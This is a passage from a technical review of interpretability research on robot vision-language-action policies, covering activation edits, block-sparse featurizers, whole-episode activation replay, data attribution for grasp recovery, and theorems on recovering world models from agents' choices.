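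The study attributes the arc to the joint's limits, but the action expert also receives the joint angle as a number that does not reset after a full turn. One of the study's tests suggests that this input matters. In simulation, the researchers drove the joint past its limit through a full turn, until the camera images were identical to those at the start. The vision-language part returned exactly to its starting activation, but the action expert did not. An untrained network given the same number would probably also keep the two ends apart, so the arc is weak evidence of anything the policy has learned.

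The more important result came from editing the angle. Shifting the activations in a fixed direction cannot do this, because they lie on an arc and the direction along an arc keeps changing. The researchers trained a small network to map the activations onto a circle, rotated the point on the circle, and mapped it back. For each degree of this rotation, the next planned movement turned the wrist a third of a degree in the opposite direction. When they kept up the edit for 32 steps, the wrist turned 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle, again in the opposite direction.

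The proposed explanation is that some activations encode the policy's estimate of the current state (*beliefs*), while others encode what it is about to do (*actions*). If an edit changes the estimate, the policy corrects for an error that doesn't exist.

The controller that pushes a block along a rail behaves in the same way. Give it a movable target $r$, so that its force is

$$-4(x - r) - 8v.$$

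The block comes to rest at $x = r$. If we add 1 to the value that the controller uses for the block's position, the force becomes $-4(x + 1 - r) - 8v$, and the block comes to rest at $r - 1$. If we add 1 to the value for the target instead, the block comes to rest at $r + 1$. But if all the recordings come from blocks that have already reached their targets, $x$ and $r$ are equal in every recording, and a probe for position scores perfectly on either value. An auditor therefore can't tell from the probe's accuracy which of the two it has found.

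In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, some movement features in π0.5 drove the arm the wrong way. These features may likewise have been beliefs about the action expert's draft.

The researchers used an optimiser to find changes in the action expert's activations that reversed the planned gripper command while keeping the arm still. The reversal was expected, since they had optimised for it. The more informative result is that a single direction accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance in these changes, and in a late layer it matched the direction separating ordinary activations with an open gripper from those with a closed one. Edits along that direction alone also disturbed the arm, so the gripper command is not fully separate from the rest of the movement. The robot never carried out the edited plans.

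In the later layers of the vision-language part, a probe could still read the gripper command accurately, but from layer 28 onward the optimised edits reversed the command no more often than a control edit did.

### Reading a pause as a new stage

The four phases of a pick-and-place task are reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. A linear classifier identified the phase from the activations of MolmoBot's action expert with an average accuracy of 92 per cent across the four. MolmoBot has no memory of its earlier actions, so it must infer the phase again each time it plans.

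The researchers tested for reliance on motion by making the scene appear to stand still. At selected moments, they gave the policy two copies of its current image instead of the current image and the one from eight steps earlier. During reaching, this moved the decoded phase toward grasping. The planned movements changed too. The share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points during reaching, fell by 68 points during placing, and did not change during transport.

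The researchers suggest that the policy has learned to operate the gripper when the arm is still, because the arm usually stops in the training demonstrations when the gripper opens or closes. If so, a robot that stops because something blocks its path might close its gripper on nothing. The experiment makes this plausible but does not confirm it, because it changed only the images and did not stop a moving arm. It also tested only MolmoBot. Linear classifiers could also identify the phase in π0.5 and MolmoAct2, but the researchers gave those models only one image per camera, which contains no motion. They also defined the phases in those recordings by how far the gripper was open, which a model may be able to detect directly.

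The code for contact with the object was more robust. When the researchers moved the object into the gripper early or pulled it away during a grasp, a classifier trained on undisturbed runs still detected contact well above chance. A classifier that had learned only the usual timing of contact would have failed this test. Testing only on ordinary runs would not have revealed the difference between the two codes.

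### Features with several numbers

All these shapes came from researchers who chose a quantity in advance and varied it. To find curved codes without labels, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed *block-sparse featurizers*. These resemble SAEs, but each feature is a block of $b$ numbers instead of one. The reconstruction of an activation $x$ is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g(x)\, D_g,$$

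where $z_g$ is a row of $b$ numbers and $D_g$ contains $b$ directions. In the simplest version, the featurizer calculates $z_g$ for every block, keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$ and sets the rest to zero. The length of a block indicates how strongly its feature is present, and the numbers within it indicate which value the feature has. With $b = 1$, the method is an ordinary SAE of the type that keeps only its $k$ strongest features.

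The helix illustrates the advantage. One block can represent the whole curve with three numbers, $(t, \cos t, \sin t)$. An SAE could also use one feature per coordinate, but nothing would mark the three features as belonging together. Because an SAE is limited to a few features at a time, it does better to give each stretch of the curve its own feature. In the example from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), the SAE splits the helix into many such pieces.

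Fel and colleagues tested their blocks on artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and similar shapes. The blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variance, while single SAE features recovered about 53 per cent. They had built the data to fit the method's assumptions, so the test confirms only that the method works when those assumptions hold.

The evidence for robots comes from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers*, which trained three-number blocks and matching SAEs on MolmoAct2, π0.5 and MolmoBot. It used about 50 million activations per layer and kept each token separate, so its SAEs are a stronger comparison than earlier ones that averaged over tokens. One block in π0.5 tracked the gripper's position in space, although the model receives only joint angles. Another activated for pictures of containers and for words such as "bowl", with different words in different regions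 of the block.

The researchers then compared the two methods by steering MolmoAct2. Two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. Copying in activations from a run that targeted the other object redirected the planned movement. At each of three places in the network, the researchers searched for the smallest set of features that reproduced at least 75 per cent of this effect, then tested that set under conditions not used in the search.

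| Where the edit was made | Blocks needed | Effect recovered | SAE features needed | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image tokens covering the table | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The token from which the model reads out its action | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The edit needed fewer blocks than SAE units at the first two places, but each block contains three numbers. At the image tokens, 20.4 blocks contain about 61 numbers, compared with 36 for the SAE, which also recovered more of the effect. At the last place, one unit of either kind was enough, and the edit added the same vector in every scene, so a single direction could redirect the arm whatever shape the target's position has there.

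Blocks did better than SAE features when the robot actually carried out the task. The researchers told it to put one object in a basket and edited the object's name throughout the run. The robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks and 45 of 60 with SAE features. A third of the trials involved a towel and a computer mouse, and the SAE's worst result came from redirecting the robot from the towel to the mouse, which succeeded in only 4 of 10 trials. The researchers did not try the other two kinds of edit in this setting, where an edit to the image tokens, for instance, would have to follow the objects as they moved across the image.

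### Tracing recovery to the training data

The same study used a block to trace where a skill came from. When π0.5 misses a grasp, it usually reopens its gripper and tries again. The researchers labelled 81 moments of recovery and 25 successful grasps in their own recordings. One block in layer 9 was active in 56 of the recovery moments and none of the successful grasps.

They used this block to search DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and it flagged recoveries in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes. They then trained a new policy from the base version of π0.5, keeping the images but leaving out the training signal for any short sequence of movements that overlapped a flagged moment. This affected 1.38 per cent of the action tokens.

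To test the result, an experimenter closed the gripper before the robot reached the object. The policy trained on all the data reopened it after 3.1 seconds on average, and the policy trained without the flagged moments after 12.9 seconds. (These figures come from the study's table of 15 trials. The figures in its text are 1.9 and 14.3 seconds, for five trials.) Removing randomly chosen moments instead increased the delay only to 4.3 seconds, and removing those chosen by the best of the other selection methods increased it to 5.7 seconds. When the experimenter didn't interfere, the policy trained without the flagged moments completed all 20 attempts at an ordinary task, about as quickly as the original policy.

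According to the abstract, this removes the behaviour, but on average the robot still reopened its gripper within 13 seconds, so "greatly delays" would be more accurate. The experiment also does not show that the block's curved shape was needed. The search used only how strongly and how widely the block was active, and the researchers did not compare it with a search based on SAE features.

Even so, this is unusually direct evidence about knowledge in fixed weights. Like the evidence from the block controllers trained on different masses, it comes from comparing policies that were trained differently, but here the comparison involves a real skill. It took a lot of computing power, since training each policy required 32 high-end processors. It shows which examples taught the robot to recover, but not how the weights produce a second attempt after a missed grasp.

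### The same shape with different dynamics

Curved or multi-dimensional features describe a variable more accurately. An angle or a position can be one feature instead of a dozen fragments, and an edit can follow the curve instead of leaving it. But the shape of the code does not determine how the variable's value changes.

Two networks can keep their memory on the same circle, at an angle $\theta$ between $-180$ and $180$ degrees, but update it differently. In the first, each step adds 10 degrees, so the memory keeps circling and could keep the rhythm of a gait. In the second, each step halves $\theta$, so the memory settles at zero. If researchers record both networks from many starting angles, they will find the same circle. A block-sparse featurizer could represent both with the same two-dimensional block, and a probe could read the angle equally well in either. To tell the networks apart,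 the researchers would have to follow the memory from one step to the next. The onion code depends on such steps even more, because most stored symbols become readable only as the network removes the earlier ones.

In a VLA without memory, a variable such as the wrist angle changes through the closed loop, so the full response to the wrist edits appeared only when the edits stayed in place while the robot kept acting.

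## Replaying a robot's activations in a different scene

Researchers can also use edits that last for a whole run to test whether a VLA moves to the object it sees or repeats a path from training. Each object is usually in about the same place in the training recordings, so a feature that is active when the robot reaches for a can of soup is also active when it reaches for the soup's usual place. Steering that feature can't show whether the robot is following the object or the location. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by replacing a policy's activations with those from another task. They conclude that VLAs learn *coordinate-bound motor programs*, stored movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The replay experiments support this less strongly than the paper suggests, but tests of unmodified policies point to a similar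 conclusion.

### Patching a whole episode

Activation patching usually copies activations during a single run of the network. Grant and colleagues extended it to whole episodes. They recorded a policy's activations while it successfully performed task A, then gave the robot the scene and instruction for task B. At every step $t$ they overwrote the activations at chosen layers with the recorded ones,

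$$H^B_t \leftarrow H^A_t,$$

and let the rest of the network run normally. In π0.5, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action tokens, one for each planned time step. The expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so these are its last two.

To measure which task the robot followed, they compared its action $a_t$ with the actions $a^A_t$ and $a^B_t$ from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

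$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a^A_t) - \cos(a_t, a^B_t).$$

A positive value means that the action points more in task A's direction than in task B's. The *override rate* is

$$\Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big].$$

The override rate leaves out ties, where the two similarities differ by 0.05 or less, so it can be high even when most steps are ties. If 39 of 100 steps clearly match task A, one clearly matches task B and 60 are ties, the override rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5 per cent.

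Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs. One was OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. Three others, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, have between 450 million and three billion parameters and connect vision to movement in different ways.

| Model | Episodes | Override rate without ties | Rate with ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
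| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | not given for this measure |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Only π0.5 gives a clear result under either count. When Grant and colleagues compared the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's actions and counted ties, the override rate was 52.8 per cent for X-VLA and only 6.7 per cent for GR00T. Under replay, the robots completed task B in only 0 to 5 per cent of episodes, and the policy often failed at both tasks, so a low override rate doesn't mean that it resisted the replay.

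Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low rate to its design, in which the action expert repeatedly takes input from the vision-language part. However, their intervention was also weaker in SmolVLA. They replaced a layer's full output in the other models, but in SmolVLA they replaced only what one block inside the layer adds, so the rest of the live signal passed through. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SmolVLA's design caused the low rate.

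The override rate is also weak evidence of whether the arm retraces a path. In one test on π0.5, the rate was 100 per cent when the researchers replayed the recorded steps in order and 87 per cent when they shuffled them. Movements from task A probably point roughly towards its objects in any order. A stricter measure stretches or compresses two paths in time to align them, then compares their shapes. By this measure, 87 per cent of π0.5's paths were closer to task A's than to task B's. For long tasks, the figure was only 46 per cent of 24 episodes, which Grant and colleagues attribute to replay cutting those runs short.

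The simulated results have a more basic problem. Apparently 1,614 of π0.5's 1,968 episodes came from LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that share one scene. Task A's objects are in their usual places during task B, so a robot that repeats task A's path ends up in the same spot as one that goes to task A's objects. An experiment would have to move the objects to distinguish these two behaviors.

### Moving the object on a real arm

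Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 to control a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, using 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The trained model succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then replayed activations between two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When the arm was instructed to move the toy, replaying activations from the stacking task made it stack the blocks in all 26 runs. When it was instructed to stack the blocks, replaying activations from the toy task made it move the toy in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. Without replay, the arm performed the task it wasn't instructed to do in none of 49 runs. When the researchers inserted random vectors of the same length instead, it did so in one of 48 runs. The effect therefore depends on the content of the recorded activations and not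 just on the size of the disturbance.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, usually on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Without replay, the same policy reached for the moved object when given the matching instruction. This comparison is essential for interpreting the result, but Grant and colleagues give no count for it.

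### What replay cuts off

The arm returns to the old position almost entirely because of where the researchers intervened. *FailPatch* (2026) describes how the action expert in π0.5 passes 50 action-token vectors to a final projection, which produces the movement. Overwriting the last layer at all 50 tokens therefore prevents the current image from affecting the movement.

The refinement process described earlier shows this exactly. Let $v_k$ be the expert's estimated change at step $k$, and suppose that during the recording it started from noise $\varepsilon_A$ and ended with the movement $m_A$. Then

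$$m_A = \varepsilon_A + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} v_k.$$

Replay fixes every $v_k$ at its recorded value. If the new run starts from noise $\varepsilon_B$, the movement is

$$m = m_A + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A).$$

Neither the camera image nor the instruction appears in this formula. With the same noise as before, $m = m_A$, and the robot repeats the recorded movement exactly. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, and they reused the recorded noise on the real arm. (Their main simulated runs used new noise. In two checks this changed the movement by 2.18 and 3.73, although the movement itself had a size of only 1.03.)

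A policy that tracked objects perfectly would produce the same result. The controller that pushes a block to a movable target is an example. If we record its force at every moment while the target is at 0, then move the target to 1 and replay those forces from the same start, the block stops at 0, although the controller would have pushed it to 1 if left alone. Likewise, the 50 runs on the real arm show that the last layers of π0.5 contain a movement already computed for the object's old position. The runs don't show how the policy computed that movement, or what it would do if it could use the new image.

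The results also don't show that the movement is tied to absolute positions. In the simulator, each action is a small displacement of the gripper, so the same sequence from a different starting point would end somewhere else. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the path could be relative to the scene instead of the workspace. They suggest testing this by shifting the whole simulated world, but did not do so.

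They also varied the amount of training data, and policies trained on 10, 30 and 100 per cent of the demonstrations all followed the replayed task in 54 of 54 runs. They take this as evidence that a shortage of data does not cause the binding. But replay through the last layer should work however much a policy has learned, so the result can't rule out that more data would help. They predict that more varied training will make policies harder to override. If the formula above is right, though, even a policy trained with objects all over the table would repeat the old movement.

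Partial replay is more informative, because it leaves some of the live signal in place. Grant and colleagues mixed live and recorded activations in π0.5,

$$(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{recorded}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.25$, 4 of 35 runs followed task A and 19 completed task B. At $\alpha = 0.5$, 34 followed task A and 3 completed task B. The block controller would recover from a half-strength version of this test, because the half that still responds to the target would pull the block to 1 once the recorded force had faded. π0.5 seldom recovered, which suggests that its corrections are weak once something has pulled it off course. This doesn't settle whether the live half was steering the robot toward an object or toward a remembered place.

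### Editing the goal while the robot can still see

The robot can still use its camera when the edit is made nearer the input. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction to the activations of the instruction tokens in layer 2 of the model's vision-language part. They computed this direction from the difference between activations in runs with the real instruction and runs with filler.

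With this edit, the robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes. It completed 12 with filler alone, 6 with a random direction of the same size and 139 with the real instruction. One direction early in the network can therefore select the task, and the later layers can still use the image to carry it out. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T but not on OpenVLA-OFT. SmolVLA needed a different vector for each instruction token.

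Grant and colleagues computed and tested these edits in the same scene, so their results show that the robot can resume a task it already knows in that scene. Moving the object while the edit is in place would test coordinate binding much better than replaying the last layers. If the arm went to the object's new position, the edit would have selected the object or the task, whereas if it went to the old position, the policy would not have used the new position even though it was visible.

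The layer matters in other experiments too. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used activation patching on π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, and found that the information that shapes movement reaches the action expert through a narrow band of middle-to-late layers. Patching those layers could show what the expert receives before it settles on a movement. In a preliminary test in *STAGE* (2026), researchers patched one middle layer of OpenVLA with activations for a different target, and the action moved towards the one for the new target in only 37 of 100 examples. Depending on the layer, a patch can therefore do anything from very little to determining the whole movement.

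### How unmodified policies handle moved objects

Tests on unedited policies give better evidence for remembered places. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Changing the layout, by adding objects or moving the target, lowered success by 15 to 61 percentage points. For several models, including π0, moving the target caused most of the drop and adding objects made little difference. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where objects usually are rather than how to recognise them.

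Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-PRO* that the arm went to an object's old position even when the object had moved only slightly. When they removed the object, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed on nothing. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object had moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 reached that point at about 0.4. With objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time in any group of tasks, compared with more than 90 per cent on the standard benchmark.

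These policies do use the camera image. In Fei and colleagues' tests, moving the camera but not the objects reduced π0's success rate from 94 to 16 per cent, which would not have happened if the arm went to a stored position whatever the camera showed. But the policies may use the image more to recognise a familiar scene, such as the one with the soup, than to detect that the soup is 10 cm further left.

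Success rates alone can't separate these possibilities, since an arm may go to the right object and fail to grasp it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) therefore records where the gripper first closes. The researchers swapped the requested object with another one and tested six VLAs. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training, which was where the other object now stood. π0.5 usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. So π0.5 can sometimes follow an object to a new place, even in a benchmark whose training scenes hardly vary.

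They also found that the instruction determines which remembered place π0 and π0.5 go to. When they asked for a different object, the models went to where that object had been in training. This conflicts with Grant and colleagues' view that the scene determines the movement and that language matters only when the scene leaves the task unclear. Their evidence is that changing the object's name did not shift the gripper's final position. But the largest share of those episodes came from LIBERO-Object, where every task ends with an object in a basket. A robot that correctly fetched a different object would also finish at the basket, so the place where the gripper first closes is the better measure.

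Their other language tests do show that π0.5 follows instructions poorly. With an empty instruction, its success fell from 91 to 32 per cent on LIBERO-Object and from 93 to 6 per cent on LIBERO-Goal, where the robot can't tell from the scene which of the ten tasks to do. Yet when told *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Linear probes could classify the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy, so its activations contained this information, but it affected the robot's behaviour much less than it should have. OpenVLA-OFT relied on language even less on LIBERO-Object, where it succeeded 96 per cent of the time with no instruction.

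The brittleness also depends on the policy's training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 averaged 85.7 per cent across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, far better than the policies that Fei and colleagues tested. That average includes changes to lighting, backgrounds and image noise, so it doesn't show how well π0.5 copes with moved objects. Still, coordinate binding looks like a common result of training on scenes that barely change, not a fixed property of VLAs. The UR10e policy's ability to reach a moved object fits this, though Grant and colleagues would need to report how often it succeeded.

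### Removing single features

Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 SAEs on the five VLAs. They linked features to concepts such as "open" or "bowl", set one feature at a time to zero, and measured success on each task. The share of concept-task pairs in which this had no effect on success ranged from 28 per cent for SmolVLA to 92 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT.

They infer that the models spread each concept over several features, so the others make up for a missing one. That is plausible, but removing a feature that merely accompanies a concept would also have no effect. Removing groups of related features together would help distinguish these explanations.

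The effects in π0.5's action expert were closer to all or nothing. Across the model, 54 per cent of feature removals changed nothing, but in most of the expert's layers at least 40 per cent of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. As in Jin and colleagues' tests, such large drops are weak evidence of what each feature does.

### Averaging away the plan

Like Jin and colleagues, Grant and colleagues ran the robots on SAE reconstructions. They compared SAEs that process each action token separately, SAEs that process the average of all action tokens, and SAEs trained to change smoothly over time.

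| Model | Success without an SAE | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens | Smooth over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% |

For π0.5, averaging destroyed the skill even though the SAE explained over 95 per cent of the variance in what it was trained to reconstruct. Each of π0.5's 50 action tokens stands for a different moment in the planned movement. Suppose one coordinate is $+1$ in the 25 tokens before the gripper should close and $-1$ in the 25 after. The average is 0, which an SAE can reconstruct perfectly, but writing 0 back into all 50 tokens erases the information about when to close the gripper.

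This lends some support to Ahmed and colleagues' criticism of Swann and colleagues, who averaged tokens before looking for features. But much of the drop in success comes from writing the average back into the model, which Swann and colleagues did not need to do to find their features. In a single comparison on OpenVLA-OFT, Grant and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edit, and success with averaged tokens rose from 0 to 73 per cent. They did not try this on π0.5.

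Grant and colleagues' claim that the effect of averaging depends on the model's design is less certain. In the same comparison, replacing activations with the averaged reconstruction gave 3 per cent success for X-VLA and 2 per cent for GR00T, whereas the table gives 80 and 83 per cent. They say the table's figures also come from replacement, but elsewhere report that X-VLA and GR00T tolerate averaging only when the original activations are kept. The difference between models may therefore be partly due to how the researchers wrote the reconstruction back.

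### Smoothing away small changes

The smooth SAEs are trained with an extra term that rewards similar codes at neighbouring time steps and different codes elsewhere. The idea comes from language models, where a topic usually lasts for many words. In robots, the term removed differences that the policy needed. At one layer of π0.5, it raised the cosine similarity between neighbouring codes from 0.857 to 0.997, reducing the angle between them from about 31 degrees to 4. The reconstruction still captured at least 97 per cent of the variance, but the policy's success rate fell from 81 to 71 per cent on average and from 70 to 47 per cent on long tasks.

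Grant and colleagues explain that mostly the same features are active at neighbouring steps, so the SAE can satisfy the new term by giving each one nearly the same strength at both. But small differences in strength between steps can indicate how far a reach or a grasp has progressed. The carrying feature that Swann and colleagues found works this way.

Success also fell on the other four models, though not always for this reason. The smooth SAEs for OpenVLA-OFT were trained on much less data. Their neighbouring codes never became nearly identical, but their reconstructions were poor, and that could explain the drop without any loss of timing information. Grant and colleagues used only the default strength for the smoothing term. A weaker setting might group related moments without erasing the progress between them.

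## Recovering an agent's knowledge from its choices

Replaying activations requires access to a network's internals. An auditor without that access can still observe an agent's choices, which may reveal what it knows. For example, the force a controller applied to a block revealed the mass it had trained on, provided the controller braked optimally. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a much more general result. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals with a limited failure rate, its choices contain enough information to work out how its environment responds to actions.

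They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it. The theorem contradicts Brooks only for agents that meet its assumptions, and few robots meet them.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always observes the true state, and it can get from any state to any other. (A robot that can break a cup for good violates this last condition.)

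Goals consist of simple conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can chain several conditions in a fixed order, and it can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or alerting an engineer. A goal's *depth* is the number of conditions in its longest chain. The agent picks an action based on the goal and the history so far, without randomness.

The theorem compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to a certain depth $n$, its success rate must satisfy

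$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max P(\text{success}).$$

If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ has to achieve it at least 30 per cent of the time. Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate every $P_{ss'}(a)$. If the true value is $p$, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Richens and colleagues call these estimates a world model. The estimates become more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. The proof uses only a small set of simple goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything.

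### Finding where the choice switches

Suppose a robot's open gripper is around a cup, and closing the gripper secures the cup with probability 0.7. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a left button, then try the grasp ten times and succeed at most $k$ times, or it can press a right button, then try ten times and succeed more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

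The robot can always return to the cup, so its best chance of achieving either alternative depends only on how many of the ten grasps succeed. That number follows a binomial distribution.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | Right |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | Right |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | Left |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | Left |

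As we raise $k$, an optimal robot switches from right to left at $k = 7$. The procedure subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of $(7 - 0.5)/10 = 0.65$. Only the robot's first action matters, so nobody has to run the ten attempts. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state yields the whole model.

A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may choose any alternative whose chance is at least half that of the other. Both buttons are then acceptable at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, where the theorem bounds the error at 0.20.

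With 1,000 attempts, the largest possible error falls to 0.02. The number of successes is then very likely to be close to 700, so for nearly every $k$ one alternative is far more likely than the other. Even an agent with $\delta = 0.9$ has to avoid the alternatives that are almost certain to fail, and its error is still at most 0.05.

Rare events are harder to recover. For an accident that happens once in 1,000 grasps, the error bound after 1,000 attempts by a perfect agent is 0.001, as large as the probability itself. Richens and colleagues suggest using recovered models to make capable agents safer, but these models could leave out the accidents that an auditor most needs to know about.

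Goals that concern only the next step reveal even less. To secure the cup immediately, the robot only needs to pick the action with the best chance, and this choice doesn't show whether that chance is 0.7 or 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such goals even if its choices place no limit on the transition probabilities. In the extreme case, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. An agent judged only on immediate outcomes therefore doesn't need a world model in this sense.

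### Trying the procedure on agents that break the rules

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent chose between two alternatives, one requiring an unbroken run of successes and the other an unbroken run of failures. They calculated the probability from the run lengths at which the agent switched from one alternative to the other. They tested ten agents for each amount of training, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

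For goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still worked despite these failures, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth that the agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4 per cent.

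However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, so the procedure recovered a model that the researchers had built in. This probably also explains why deeper goals helped so little for the least experienced agents. Going from depth 10 to depth 600 reduced their error only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own inaccurate estimates. The experiment shows that choices can reveal a model that an agent plans with. A test on agents without a built-in model would be more informative, and Richens and colleagues propose trying the procedure on existing agents that learn to follow goals of this kind.

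### What the choices reveal about a skill

The recovered probabilities do not show where the agent keeps its knowledge. A robot could store a table of first moves in which the entry for the cup is to press the right button if $k$ is 6 or less and the left button otherwise. This table is enough to recover 0.65, but the robot has never calculated a probability and no part of it represents one. The block controller's brake coefficient reflected a mass in much the same way.

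Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), could suggest that the agent consults its model, so "contain" would describe the result better than "need".

The goals in the proof also test something closer to what Ryle called knowing-that than to skill, or knowing-how. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that because the goals have no time limit, the agent can pursue them optimally by moving at random after its first action. It only has to judge correctly which alternative is more likely. A robot could therefore grasp cups as reliably as its gripper allows and still press the wrong button, because it has never had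 to judge its odds. Another robot could press the right button every time and then move at random until its gripper happened to close around the cup.

Many controllers couldn't be tested this way because they don't accept such goals. Beer's circle-catching agent has no input for a goal, and the walking ANYmal receives only a commanded velocity. VLAs accept instructions, but π0.5 nearly always carried out a task it was told not to do. So its response to "either at most seven times or more than seven" would be unlikely to reflect a comparison of probabilities.

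Another obstacle is the number of probabilities to test. The test environment has 2,000 with only 20 states and 5 actions, and dividing a robot's joint angles into cells would produce far too many. An auditor could use coarser states, such as "cup in gripper" and "cup on table", but the chance of a successful grasp would then depend on details that the states leave out, such as the angle of the cup's handle. The theorem assumes that this chance is fixed.

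*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a similar but more limited result, which covers only the part of the environment involved in actions that an agent can usefully take in a given situation. An agent that reliably achieves its intended effects with those actions encodes a model of those actions, though the error grows rapidly if the intended effects are poorly specified. The result would apply to a robot that handles cups well but knows nothing about the rest of the kitchen.

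### Agents that randomise, forget or cannot see

The original theorem excludes policies that choose partly at random, as many trained policies do. Cifuentes extends it to them if $\delta$ is below 0.5. This type of test needs that limit because a policy that chooses between the two buttons by coin toss achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. Randomness also makes the estimates less certain. For the cup, with $\delta = 0.2$, it raises the bound from 0.16 to 0.37 for ten attempts and from 0.016 to 0.022 for 1,000.

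Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. For agents that don't randomise, it is enough to use alternatives made of unbroken runs, like those in the experiment above. The error then shrinks at a rate of $\log n / n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) limits the agent's average failure rate instead of its failure rate on every goal, which is closer to what Richens and colleagues tested. One part of the resulting bound on the model's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the other depends on the average failure rate and does not shrink. If the agent fails 4 per cent of the time on average, relative to the best agent, the second part is always above 0.04. Deeper goals therefore no longer guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model.

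Agents that can't observe the full state are more relevant to robots. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for them, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, and an agent moving at random can achieve them without noticing. It only has to know the odds in advance. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if slow progress carried a penalty, as it does for most real tasks.

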